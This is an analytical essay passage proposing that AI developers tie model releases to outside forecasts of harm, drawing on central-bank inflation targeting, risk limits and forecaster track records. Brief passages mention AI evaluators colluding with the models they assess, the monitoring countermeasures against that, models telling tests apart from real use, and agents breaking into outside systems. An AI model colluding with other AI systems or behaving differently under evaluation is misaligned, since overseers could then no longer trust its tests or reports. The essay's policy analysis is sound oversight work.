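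A central bank could commit to a formula for the interest rate instead. Svensson calls this an instrument rule, and calls a commitment to an objective, or to a condition that the forecast must meet, a targeting rule. The best-known instrument rule is the one that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

$$i_t = 4 + 1.5(\pi_t - 2) + 0.5y_t$$

With inflation at 2.5% and an output gap of 0.5%, Taylor's formula gives an interest rate of 5%. The flexible bank in the example would set 6% and the strict one 6.9%. The example's numbers are invented, so this comparison is not evidence against the formula.

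The formula has advantages. Outsiders can check it with two figures, although estimating one of them, the output gap, takes some judgement. Svensson also cites research in which rules of this type performed tolerably well across several models of the American economy. Janet Yellen, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, told colleagues in January 1995 that a similar rule described fairly well what they had been doing since 1986. She preferred that kind of rule to inflation targeting, if they wanted a rule at all.

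Svensson's main objection is that a formula leaves out anything its author didn't include. A stock-market crash or a financial crisis abroad can change the outlook for inflation long before it affects current inflation or output. A bank that targets a forecast can revise it and act at once, instead of waiting for those figures to change as the formula requires. A small country that trades a lot would need to add the exchange rate, foreign interest rates and other variables to its formula, and economists have not agreed on how much weight to give them. The formula would also go out of date as economists learned more about the economy.

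Some economists, including Taylor, treat the formula as a guideline that a bank may sometimes depart from. Svensson finds this too vague because it does not specify when a departure is justified. A bank could instead try to write down the best response to every possible event, but the result would be too complicated for anyone to tell whether the bank was following it. Svensson points out that by 2003 no central bank had committed to a simple instrument rule, despite the academic work in favour of one.

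A targeting rule sets the result that the bank must aim for and lets the bank choose how to reach it. Outsiders therefore have to judge a forecast, which is harder than putting two numbers into a formula. When Svensson claims that targeting rules are easier to verify, he is comparing them with the complicated ideal rule. They are harder to verify than Taylor's simple rule.

Anthropic's early policy resembled an instrument rule in its fixed pairs of capabilities and safeguards, and the company kept rewriting it. A limit on forecast risk would not need rewriting whenever someone invented a new safeguard or a new kind of attack. The forecaster would take the change into account, but outsiders would have to trust the forecaster.

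### Woodford's case for publishing the forecast

Older ways of holding a central bank accountable were easy to check but had little to do with what people wanted from it. *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* (Woodford, 2007) gives two examples. Under the gold standard, anyone could see whether the bank still exchanged money for gold at the fixed price, but the value of gold against other goods could drift for years. Later, some banks promised steady growth in the money supply, but the link between money and inflation turned out to be unreliable except over long periods.

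Woodford argues that a central bank can aim at its real goal and still let the public check its work if it publishes its projections and uses them to explain its decisions. Several times a year, the public can see whether the bank's interest-rate policy is consistent with returning inflation to target. People also learn how the bank reacts to news, which helps them predict what it will do next. When inflation is temporarily high, a credible projection that it will fall back can stop people from building the high figure into wages and prices.

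Targeting a forecast works only if the forecast rests on a believable conditioning assumption, which is what the forecaster takes as given. An inflation forecast depends on what the bank does with interest rates in the meantime. For years, the Bank of England published projections that assumed its rate would not change. In February 2004, with the rate at 4%, the projection showed inflation reaching the 2% target after two years, as intended, and then continuing to rise. Woodford points out that anyone who believed this projection should also have expected the Bank to raise its rate within a year or so, which contradicted the projection's own assumption. Financial markets did expect a rise, and the Bank did raise its rate. From August that year, the Bank relied on projections that used the markets' expected path of interest rates.

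Woodford also describes how a bank could abuse the method. It could keep interest rates low today while always projecting that it will bring inflation down in two years. Each forecast would look fine by itself, but inflation would never fall. This is the time-inconsistency problem again, and a forecast for a single date does not prevent it. He proposes that the projections meet the same condition at every future date that policy can still affect, so that the bank would have no reason to abandon its plan a year later unless something unexpected had happened. An AI developer could abuse forecasts in the same way by always promising that its safeguards will be ready before the model after next.

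Even honest forecasts can be wrong in the same direction for years. In the 1970s, the Federal Reserve badly overestimated how much the American economy could produce, because it was slow to recognise a slowdown in productivity. Woodford proposes that a central bank commit to making up for past misses. After a year or two of inflation above target, it would aim below target for a while, which would stop a biased model from causing a decade of high inflation. This part of the design doesn't carry over well to AI, because a developer can't make up for a catastrophe afterwards the way a central bank can offset a year of high inflation with a year of low inflation.

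### Practice in New Zealand, Sweden and Norway

New Zealand introduced inflation targeting in 1990, and more than twenty countries had followed by 2005. By 1998, New Zealand's central bank was publishing projected paths for inflation, the output gap, a short-term interest rate and the exchange rate over the next three years. The inflation target was 0 to 3%, and the head of the bank could lose his job if inflation went outside that range.

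Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, followed a rule of thumb close to Svensson's model. Its deputy governor Lars Heikensten explained in 1999 that the bank normally aimed to have inflation on target one to two years ahead. If it intended to take longer, for instance because a quick return would damage the economy too much, it would announce this in advance. The Riksbank at first assumed a constant interest rate in its projections and later used market expectations. In 2007, it began to publish its own forecast of the rate it would set. Its board chose the rate path whose projected outcomes its members preferred.

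Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, had started publishing its own interest-rate path in 2005, and it was more open than the others about how it chose one. Woodford quotes the criteria it printed in each report. Projected inflation should be close to the target (then 2.5%) in the medium term, and there should be "a reasonable balance" between the path for inflation and the path for output. To let readers check the second criterion, the bank used one chart to show the gap between inflation and its target and the gap between output and its sustainable level. In early 2007, inflation was below target and output was above its sustainable level, and the chart showed both gaps closing over about three years. Raising inflation to target faster would have overheated the economy further. The bank did not say how long the "medium term" was, which left it some discretion.

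Both Scandinavian banks stressed that their published interest-rate paths were forecasts, not promises. If the outlook changed, they would choose a new path at the next decision. The target stayed fixed, as did Norges Bank's published test for an acceptable projection.

### Whose forecast it is

In all these cases, the central bank produced the forecast itself. Its staff built the models, and its board could adjust the results before setting the interest rate. Svensson's version of the method calls for an internal forecast, partly because a bank that reacts mechanically to outside forecasts can end up responding to expectations about its own behaviour.

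This arrangement gives the bank an opportunity to publish forecasts that make it look good, and some institutions have taken such opportunities. But a central bank that shades its inflation forecast runs a considerable risk of being caught. Private economists publish competing forecasts of the same number, and new inflation figures come out every month or quarter, so within a few years anyone can compare many of the bank's forecasts with what happened. The bank also has no shareholders who profit when it keeps interest rates too low.

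An AI developer forecasting its own catastrophes would face much weaker checks than a central bank does. These events are rare, so a forecast of one in a thousand could be ten times too low for decades before anyone could tell from the record. Outsiders know less about the company's models than private economists know about the national economy. The company also earns money by releasing models, so it has a direct interest in a low forecast. An in-house forecast would invite the same pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

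A forecast-based commitment for AI therefore uses the central banks' rule but has somebody else make the forecast. The banks' experience shows that an institution can organise its decisions around a published forecast, and that outsiders can check those decisions before the results are known. But it provides almost no evidence on whether an institution will follow a forecast that it didn't make and can't change.

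## The parts of a forecast-based commitment for an AI developer

As a formula, a forecast-based commitment requires an AI developer to choose a plan $p$ for which

$$P_F(H_T \mid p, I) \le L$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the forecaster $F$, with information $I$, assigns to a named harm $H$ happening within a time $T$ if the developer follows the plan. $L$ is the risk limit. The developer may pick any plan that meets the condition. Withholding the model has to be one of the options, in case no release plan meets the condition.

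A central bank treats an inflation forecast below its target as a miss, just as it does a forecast above it. A risk limit is only a maximum, so a developer that gets just under it has kept its promise, and the commitment gives it no further reason to reduce the risk.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that will run agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It promises not to release the model while a panel thinks there is more than a 2% chance that its agents will break into an outside organisation's systems within twelve months. The panel's first forecast is 5%. The developer then cuts off the agents' access to most of the internet and adds a monitor that stops any agent from probing an unfamiliar system. The panel's second forecast is 1.5%, so the developer releases the model.

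These figures are illustrative. A real company's forecasts in 2026 might be much higher, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed incidents of roughly this kind. The developer would have to decide ten things in advance.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Harm | An agent running on the new model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission |
| Time horizon | Twelve months from release |
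| Conditioning assumption | The developer releases the model on the date, to the customers and with the safeguards in its written plan |
| Forecaster | A panel of five people whom the developer cannot appoint or dismiss |
| Information | The release plan, test results and records of past incidents |
| Way of combining forecasts | The median of the five |
| Risk limit | 2% |
| Required action | Hold back the release |
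| Condition for resuming | A forecast of 2% or less for a revised plan |
| Resolution | An arbitrator rules on whether a break-in happened, under criteria fixed beforehand |

### What the forecast is about

The developer has to define the harm precisely enough for strangers to agree on whether it happened. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a similar standard for risk thresholds, under which several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same ruling. "Break-in" alone does not meet that standard. An agent might log in to a stranger's server with a default password and leave at once, or a customer might order the agent to break in. The developer has to decide whether such cases count, and the decision could change the forecast severalfold.

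The definition also needs a rule for deciding which harms to attribute to the model. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) start with the legal but-for test, which counts a harm if it would not have happened without the model. They think this test alone would count too many harms, since a model may contribute slightly to a huge number of events. One option they give is to count only harms that stem directly from developing, releasing or using the model.

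A break-in is mainly a step towards harm. Koessler and colleagues note that it is usually easier to estimate the probability of such an event than of the final damage, but harder to say what probability is acceptable. Someone still has to judge how often a break-in leads to serious harm.

Twelve months is a reasonable horizon for a break-in, which an agent could carry out in its first week, but too short for a biological weapon, which might take several years to develop. The limit has to fit the horizon, since a limit of 2% a month would allow a risk of about 22% over a year. The starting date also matters, because a promise about releases would not have covered the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, which began in a test environment. A more careful developer would also apply a limit to its own testing.

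The conditioning assumption must be the plan that the developer will actually follow. The Bank of England once published forecasts that assumed an interest rate nobody expected it to keep. A developer could make the same mistake by asking for a forecast that assumes safeguards it won't have ready in time. The panel must also assume that the release will happen. Otherwise, members who expect a high forecast to stop the release could conclude that no break-in would follow, and so give a low forecast.

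### Who makes the forecast

The forecaster can be a person, a panel, a market or an AI model, as long as the developer neither makes nor controls the forecast. A developer that chooses the panel has some control over the result. Anthropic still selects its own external reviewers, but in April 2026 it took a step towards solving this problem by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the selection.

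In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) lists facts that a developer could disclose before training a model. They include the dates of the training run, the computing power, a description of the data, the security measures, the expected capabilities, and who will test the model and for how long. Outsiders can check some of these against each other, because computing power, data and training time together give a rough idea of how capable a model will be. For example, a company that reported an enormous training run but modest expected capabilities would need to explain the mismatch.

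A panel forecasting break-ins would also need to know what the agents did in tests. Companies may consider much of this information commercially sensitive, and Belfield suggests sharing the most sensitive parts only with trusted bodies such as home governments. A developer could leave out whatever looks bad, so the agreement would need penalties for concealment.

The method of combining forecasts can decide whether the developer may release a model. Suppose the five panel members put the chance of a break-in at 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 2% and 10%. The median, 1.5%, would allow the release, but the average, 3%, would not. A median limits the influence of an eccentric member, but also of a member who has noticed something the others missed. With an average, a single member could block almost any release by answering 10% every time. The developer and the panel should agree on the method before anyone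 makes a forecast, when neither knows which method would favour release.

The panel could also split the question into steps. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of a biological attack to a different assessor, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the total. For a break-in, one group might estimate a 50% chance that some agent tries to enter an outside system during the year. A second might estimate a 20% chance that an attempt gets past the developer's controls, and a third a 50% chance that the target's own defences then fail. Multiplying the three gives 5%. If the new safeguards lower the second estimate to 6%, the total falls to 1.5%. Readers could then see that the whole improvement depends on one estimate of how well the new controls work.

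### What happens after the forecast

Holding back the release is the simplest action to require. Koessler and colleagues also describe milder ones, such as running another set of tests or notifying the board or a regulator, who might have a veto. The promise in the example requires nothing if, a month after release, the forecast rises to 4%. A fuller version would require the panel to repeat its forecast every few months and the developer to restrict or withdraw the model if the forecast went above the limit.

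The condition for resuming needs some protection against repeated attempts. A panel's forecasts for the same plan can vary, so a developer whose model deserves a forecast of 2.5% could resubmit the plan until it got 1.9%. The agreement could require a real change to the plan before each new forecast, or a waiting period during which the forecast has to stay low.

Resolution matters even though the developer makes its decision long before the year is over, because the rulings build up a record of how accurate the panel's forecasts are. That record will be incomplete. The arbitrator can eventually compare the 1.5% forecast with what happened, but nobody can check the 5% forecast for the first plan, because the developer abandoned that plan.

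### The same release under the other kinds of pledge

Under an outcome promise, the developer would say that its agents will not break into anyone's systems, and it could release the model immediately. If the true risk was 5%, there would be no break-in 19 times out of 20, and the developer would appear to have been careful. The companies in the White House accord made this kind of promise in September 2026. A forecast-based commitment does not rule out a break-in either. At a risk of 1.5%, about one such release in 67 would lead to a break-in even if the developer kept its commitment.

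Under a process pledge, the developer might promise to hire hackers to test its agents and to publish their findings. It could do both, reveal serious weaknesses, and release the model with the risk still at 5%. Bad publicity might push it to add safeguards, but the pledge wouldn't require any.

If-then commitments are the most common design. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and nine of the policies contained capability thresholds. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies to adapt, includes an if-then commitment whose threshold is a model that can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer must check the identity of customers who want to use its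 advanced hacking abilities, monitor for misuse, and do its best to make the model refuse harmful requests.

If the model in the example is above this threshold, the developer adds those safeguards and releases it. If the model can manage only six-hour challenges, the developer doesn't have to add any. The safeguards might not reduce the 5% by much, because they mainly stop malicious customers, and an agent can also enter someone's system without permission while doing legitimate work. METR warns that the safeguards in its template may not be sufficient. The advantage of the if-then version is that people can agree on a test result much more easily than on a probability.

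### Abaluck's proposal

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) specifies most of the ten parts, but Abaluck wants a regulator to impose the scheme because, he argues, AI companies have too little incentive to reduce extreme risks. Companies could run a voluntary pilot, but he thinks the scheme would ultimately need the force of law.

His forecasters are AI models, which he calls evaluators. A government agency or an outside body would build several of them from different frontier models and give them read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier laboratory. Each evaluator would separately estimate the probability of particular events over the next one, three, six and twelve months if a laboratory carried on with its plans. The events might include a biological disaster or the start of runaway self-improvement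 by AI systems. A dashboard would show how the probabilities changed.

Abaluck objects to if-then commitments because a measured capability may be a poor indicator of danger, or may appear only after a dangerous change that nobody was measuring. He prefers AI forecasters to a panel or a market partly because they could quickly update their estimates whenever a laboratory's records changed. They could also cover many more questions than prediction markets, which need enough traders on each one.

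An AI forecaster built on Anthropic's Claude and given access to OpenAI's code might pass OpenAI's secrets to Anthropic. Abaluck would therefore run the forecasters in secure facilities with no outgoing connection and release only their probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator. The forecasters might also collude with the models they assess, so he would use a variety of forecasters, keep their identities secret from the laboratories, and set alarms for any communication between forecasters and models. He does not expect these measures to replace other safety work.

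If the probabilities rose above a set level, the regulator would step in. Abaluck thinks the most natural response is to pause development of frontier models during an extensive audit. The pause would end when the forecast probability of disaster if work resumed had fallen for a fixed period. The largest laboratories would also need authorisation for any training run or release with a forecast risk above a specified level.

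The evaluators would first have to show that they can predict as well as human forecasters. Disasters are too rare to test them on, so Abaluck would use more frequent events, such as model release dates, the test scores of unreleased models, and security incidents short of disaster. He also suggests having evaluators predict how much AI models could speed up larger systems. This builds on an Anthropic experiment in which the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made a small training program run about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. Until the evaluators matched superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record), the regulator would also use superforecasters' predictions. This order is sensible, but an evaluator could predict release dates very well from a company's internal calendar and still be very bad at predicting pandemics.

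Abaluck also provides a five-part template for forecast questions, which must state the conditioning event, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the place or population, and the causal role of the model. In his sample question, forecasters suppose that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 to software developers generally before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. They then estimate the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people anywhere in the world by 1 June 2029. For the incident to count, access to GPT-7 must be a but-for cause or a substantial contributing factor.

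The sample question shows how much precision the method needs, but it could be more precise. It would cover seventeen months of use if OpenAI released GPT-7 in January 2028, but only twelve if the release came in late May. The question also concerns a release without the safeguards. A high answer would be a reason to add them, but the regulator would need a second question to find out whether they were enough.

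Abaluck acknowledges a more general version of this second problem. Regulators would ideally know how much each possible intervention would lower the risk, but a forecast based on current plans shows only that something has to change. A developer making its own commitment could avoid this problem by submitting several plans and asking for a forecast on each, as the developer in the example does with two.

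Abaluck does not say how to combine the answers of evaluators that disagree, how long a forecast must stay low before work resumes, or who would decide whether an event had happened. He suggests that the regulator might use the largest of the different risks as the headline figure. With a limit of 2%, a laboratory could then pass with five separate risks of 1.9% each, although the chance of at least one of the five disasters could be over 9%. The biggest gap is the limit itself, which he leaves to a separate analysis, though he says that a 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action.

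### Choosing the limit

A developer can choose a limit by working out the expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the damage. Suppose a typical break-in does $20 million of damage. Lowering the chance of one from 5% to 1.5% reduces the expected loss from $1 million to $300,000, so the new safeguards are worth adding if they cost less than $700,000. If delaying the release to add them would cost the developer $10 million in lost profit, the same calculation seems to favour releasing at 5%. But that weighs the developer's profit against damage that strangers would suffer. The figure for a typical break-in is also a poor guide to the worst ones, such as an agent disabling a hospital's network.

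Koessler and colleagues found few regulators that had done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. One exception was in shipping, where regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit would justify the risk of one death, measuring benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would suit AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. But limits for large accidents vary enormously. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a British body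 responsible for transporting dangerous substances accepts a probability of one in a million a year, while a Swiss body responsible for fixed installations and tunnels accepts only one in 100 billion. Copying therefore does little to settle which limit an AI developer should choose, because the limit depends on which regulator it copies.

The figures quoted for AI are far higher. METR quotes "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure as an example of a risk tolerance. Some of that damage would be minor, so the comparison with fatal accidents is inexact. But for a harm that killed a million people, even a 2% limit would mean accepting 20,000 expected deaths. A tolerable limit for such a harm would have to be tiny, and a panel would struggle to tell a one-in-a-million chance from one in 100,000. This is a good reason to start with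 more frequent events, such as break-ins, where one could at least argue for a limit of a few per cent.

Many industries set two limits on risk. Activities above the upper limit are forbidden. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. This would also give a developer a reason to keep improving once it was under the upper limit. With limits of 2% and 0.2%, the developer in the example could stop at 1.5% only if it showed that the remaining safeguards were too expensive. Critics call this approach vague, and it would restore some of the discretion that a numerical limit is supposed to remove.

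A developer also has to decide what the limit applies to, most obviously a single model or the whole company. If a developer releases five models in a year, each with an independent 1.5% risk of a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in is about 7%. American regulators dealt with a similar problem in rocket launches, where they once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total about the same.

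A company-wide limit prevents a developer from splitting its risk among many models, but the required action would have to include restricting models that customers already use. If the limit is 2% and older models already account for 1.8%, a new model could add very little risk, and holding it back would not reduce the risk from the old ones. Company-wide limits also do not cap the industry's total risk. If six companies each ran a 2% risk, the chance that at least one would have a break-in would be about 11%.

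For dangers that exist without the model, such as cyberattacks in general, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase that the model causes. A forecaster would estimate the risk with the release and without it, and the limit would apply to the difference. It is hard to decide what would happen without the release. A developer could argue that its customers would otherwise use a rival's equally dangerous model, so its own release adds no risk. If every company reasoned like this, they could all act recklessly. The example avoids the problem by counting only break-ins by the developer's own agents.

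Existing company policies raise the same issue. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a July meeting between AI companies and the EU's AI Office about "marginal-risk" clauses, which a company may invoke when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office told the companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

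In 2024, Koessler and colleagues supported risk limits in principle. A limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, and it leaves the company free to invent better safeguards. But they considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base release decisions on. They recommended using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and otherwise as one consideration among several. They also warned that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

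An outside forecaster would reduce that incentive but would not make the estimates more reliable. A developer could start with a weaker commitment to run more tests and report to the board if a forecast exceeds 2%. This would be easier to defend until forecasters have established a track record, but it would leave the release decision with the company.

### Forecasts that companies already make

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI said an internal team would forecast how risks would develop, so that the company had time to prepare safety and security measures. Whether OpenAI could release a model depended on the model's current risk score, not on the forecasts. The score had to be "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Under the later version described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation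 to the company's leaders.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains more of the necessary parts. Companies can choose to sign it as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each signatory to define tiers of risk based mainly on what its models can do. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies.

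Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, and may proceed with a model only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. If they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must take measures before proceeding. Their safety margin must account for, among other things, the accuracy of similar past assessments. A forecast-based commitment could similarly lower the limit for a panel with a poor record.

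But each company makes these estimates itself and writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. It estimates dates for capabilities, and can estimate a risk with a single word such as "moderate". A signatory must explain whether and how outsiders influence its decision, but it doesn't have to give them any. The experts who led the drafting also worried about who would check the companies' work. When the Commission published the final text in July 2025, these experts wrote that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier, and called for a foresight unit.

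METR wrote its template largely to fit the EU code. A company fills in the probability of passing the next tier within a given number of months, early, middle and late dates for passing it (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles), and the reasoning behind these estimates. It can produce the forecasts internally or get them from outside. The forecasts help the company prepare safeguards in time, but the template sets no number at which the company must stop a release.

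Anthropic says in its current policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate, but it has not given any third party that power over its own releases. No developer appears to have tied a decision to an outside forecast of harm.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for companies behind the frontier, comes closest. Under this policy, staff regularly send the chief executive forecasts of when the company's models will reach certain thresholds, and the company shares its estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months. Once its models approach the frontier, the company must argue, before training a larger one, that the next step will not cross a dangerous capability threshold without the necessary safeguards. It may not train beyond the point that an outside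 organisation has approved, so that organisation can reject a prediction and stop the work. However, the company makes the prediction itself, and the prediction covers the model's capabilities rather than the likelihood of harm.

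## Which safety outcomes can be forecast, and how accurately

A central bank soon learns how good its inflation forecasts are because inflation figures are published regularly. A developer that tied its releases to a forecast of harm would get much less feedback, and how much less would depend on the kind of harm.

| Type of outcome | Examples | Chances to check a forecast | What forecasters lose compared with inflation |
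|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Benchmark results, new jailbreaks, minor security incidents | Weekly to quarterly | A stable official measure |
| Occasional | Serious misuse, an agent breaking into another company | A few a year | Also enough cases to judge a forecaster |
| Unprecedented | A mass-casualty attack, an AI takeover | None so far | Also any past rate to start from |

Even frequent events have no official measure comparable to a price index. The number of known jailbreaks depends on how hard people look for them, so a company that doubles its reward for finding them may see the count rise while its model gets safer. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, give quick and clear results. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous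 ability. An accurate forecast of a test result could therefore still mislead people about what the model can do.

Serious incidents are rarer, and outsiders hear about only some of them. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of scams, fraud and blackmail using AI-generated content, but little systematic data on how common they are. Outsiders may learn of a break-in by an agent only if the developer discloses it. If the developer doesn't, a forecaster who gave the break-in a low probability will be scored as right even though it happened.

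Forecasters have to estimate the chance of unprecedented events from arguments, which may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) discusses a safety report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, and revises the figure to one in a million to allow for mistakes in the report. For example, if there is one chance in a thousand that the reasoning is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million, and the report's own figure hardly affects it. If a developer set a limit of one in a million for a mass-casualty attack, whether a forecast fell below it would depend mostly on how likely the forecasters thought their own reasoning was to be wrong.

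### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain isn't wrong if the day stays dry. Grading such forecasts takes a scoring rule, and the most common one is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

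The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a panel member believes that there is a 6% chance of a break-in by a new model's agents. If she reports 6%, her expected score is

$$0.06 \times 0.94^2 + 0.94 \times 0.06^2 = 0.0564$$

If she reports 2% instead, so that the developer can go ahead with the release, her expected score is

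$$0.06 \times 0.98^2 + 0.94 \times 0.02^2 = 0.0580$$

Under the Brier score, misreporting a probability raises a forecaster's expected penalty by the square of the difference between the report and what they actually believe. Reporting a 6% chance as 2% adds only 0.0016, the same as reporting 56% as 52%, but it cuts the stated risk to a third. When probabilities are small, a forecaster can therefore misreport by an amount that barely affects their expected score but matters to the developer.

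A logarithmic score penalizes underestimating the risk of a rare disaster more heavily than the Brier score does. If a disaster happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get nearly the same Brier score (0.980 and 0.998), but the 0.1% forecast gets a much worse logarithmic score. With either score, though, there are few disasters on which to test forecasts.

### Why rare events defeat the score

If the true risk of a break-in is 6% per release, 94% of releases will have none. After each of those releases, a forecaster who said 2% scores better than one who correctly said 6%. The 6% forecast scores better only when a break-in happens, and there is a 54% chance that ten releases pass without one.

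Suppose a panel forecasts 2% for every release, and the true rate is 6%. To catch the error, outsiders need enough releases to have an 80% chance of detecting it, while running only a 5% risk of wrongly accusing a panel whose 2% was right. By the usual normal approximation, this takes about 115 resolved cases:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} + 0.842\sqrt{0.06 \times 0.94}}{0.06 - 0.02}\right)^2 \approx 115.7$$

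The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations corresponding to the 5% and the 80%. The approximation is a little generous for events this rare, and an exact calculation gives about 130.

A developer with five major releases a year would need 23 years to reach 115 cases, and by then the early ones would involve obsolete models. Six such companies using the same panel would get there in about four years. But one flaw in a common piece of software could cause several of the break-ins, and outsiders would then learn little more from them than from a single case. Lower limits require more cases. Telling a true rate of 0.3% from a forecast of 0.1% takes about 2,400.

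Forecasting counts instead of single events would help measure accuracy. A panel could predict how many attempted break-ins a developer's monitors will catch each month, then calculate how far off it was.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains why forecasters should be scored on all cases, including the uneventful ones. If only extreme events count, even the most skilful forecasts can look bad, and someone who predicts disaster every month will look brilliant. People tend to make this mistake after a disaster, when they look for whoever predicted it. Scoring all cases, however, brings back the problem of needing more than a hundred cases.

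### How well people have done

Some people are better at forecasting than others. In tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, the winning team picked out the top performers each year and grouped them into elite teams of superforecasters. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, they stayed accurate for two years running, over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics, and did not lose the part of their lead that would be expected to come from luck. However, superforecasters have mostly been tested on political and economic events with short deadlines.

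The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, collected forecasts of catastrophes in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. According to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute, the median superforecaster ended with a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median AI expert with 12%. For 2030, the figures were 0.01% and 0.35%. A developer that had promised to keep the 2030 risk below 0.1% could have gone ahead if it used the superforecasters' median, but not if it used the AI experts'.

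By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%.

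Across all the resolved questions, which also covered weapons and green energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both clearly beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is encouraging for a panel that uses the median.

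The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It is the closest thing to a standing panel that a developer could use. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports one of the panel's results in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In February 2026, the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI systems to beat superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting test by 2028. Superforecasters were the most bullish group on this question. Five months later, the institute reported that several AI systems had probably matched them.

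Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. For example, Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that last summer top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. This error is dangerous for a safety commitment because a panel that expects weaker models will also expect less harm.

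### Forecasts with and without safeguards

A study of biological risk comes closest to the forecast that a commitment needs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that an attack or laboratory accident would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then asked how that probability would change if large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) reached various levels of ability, and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

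| What the experts had to assume | Median forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protection against jailbreaks, a ban on releasing the weights of the most powerful models, and a legal requirement that synthetic DNA sellers screen their customers and orders. Based on these forecasts, a developer that had promised to keep the risk below 0.5% could have gone ahead only once the safeguards were in place. So experts can at least answer questions in the required form, and their answers differ between a safer plan and a more dangerous one.

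A developer couldn't simply adopt the numbers, because it can protect its own models against jailbreaks but can't pass a law on DNA orders. It would need a separate forecast that assumed only the measures within its control, which could be well above 0.4%.

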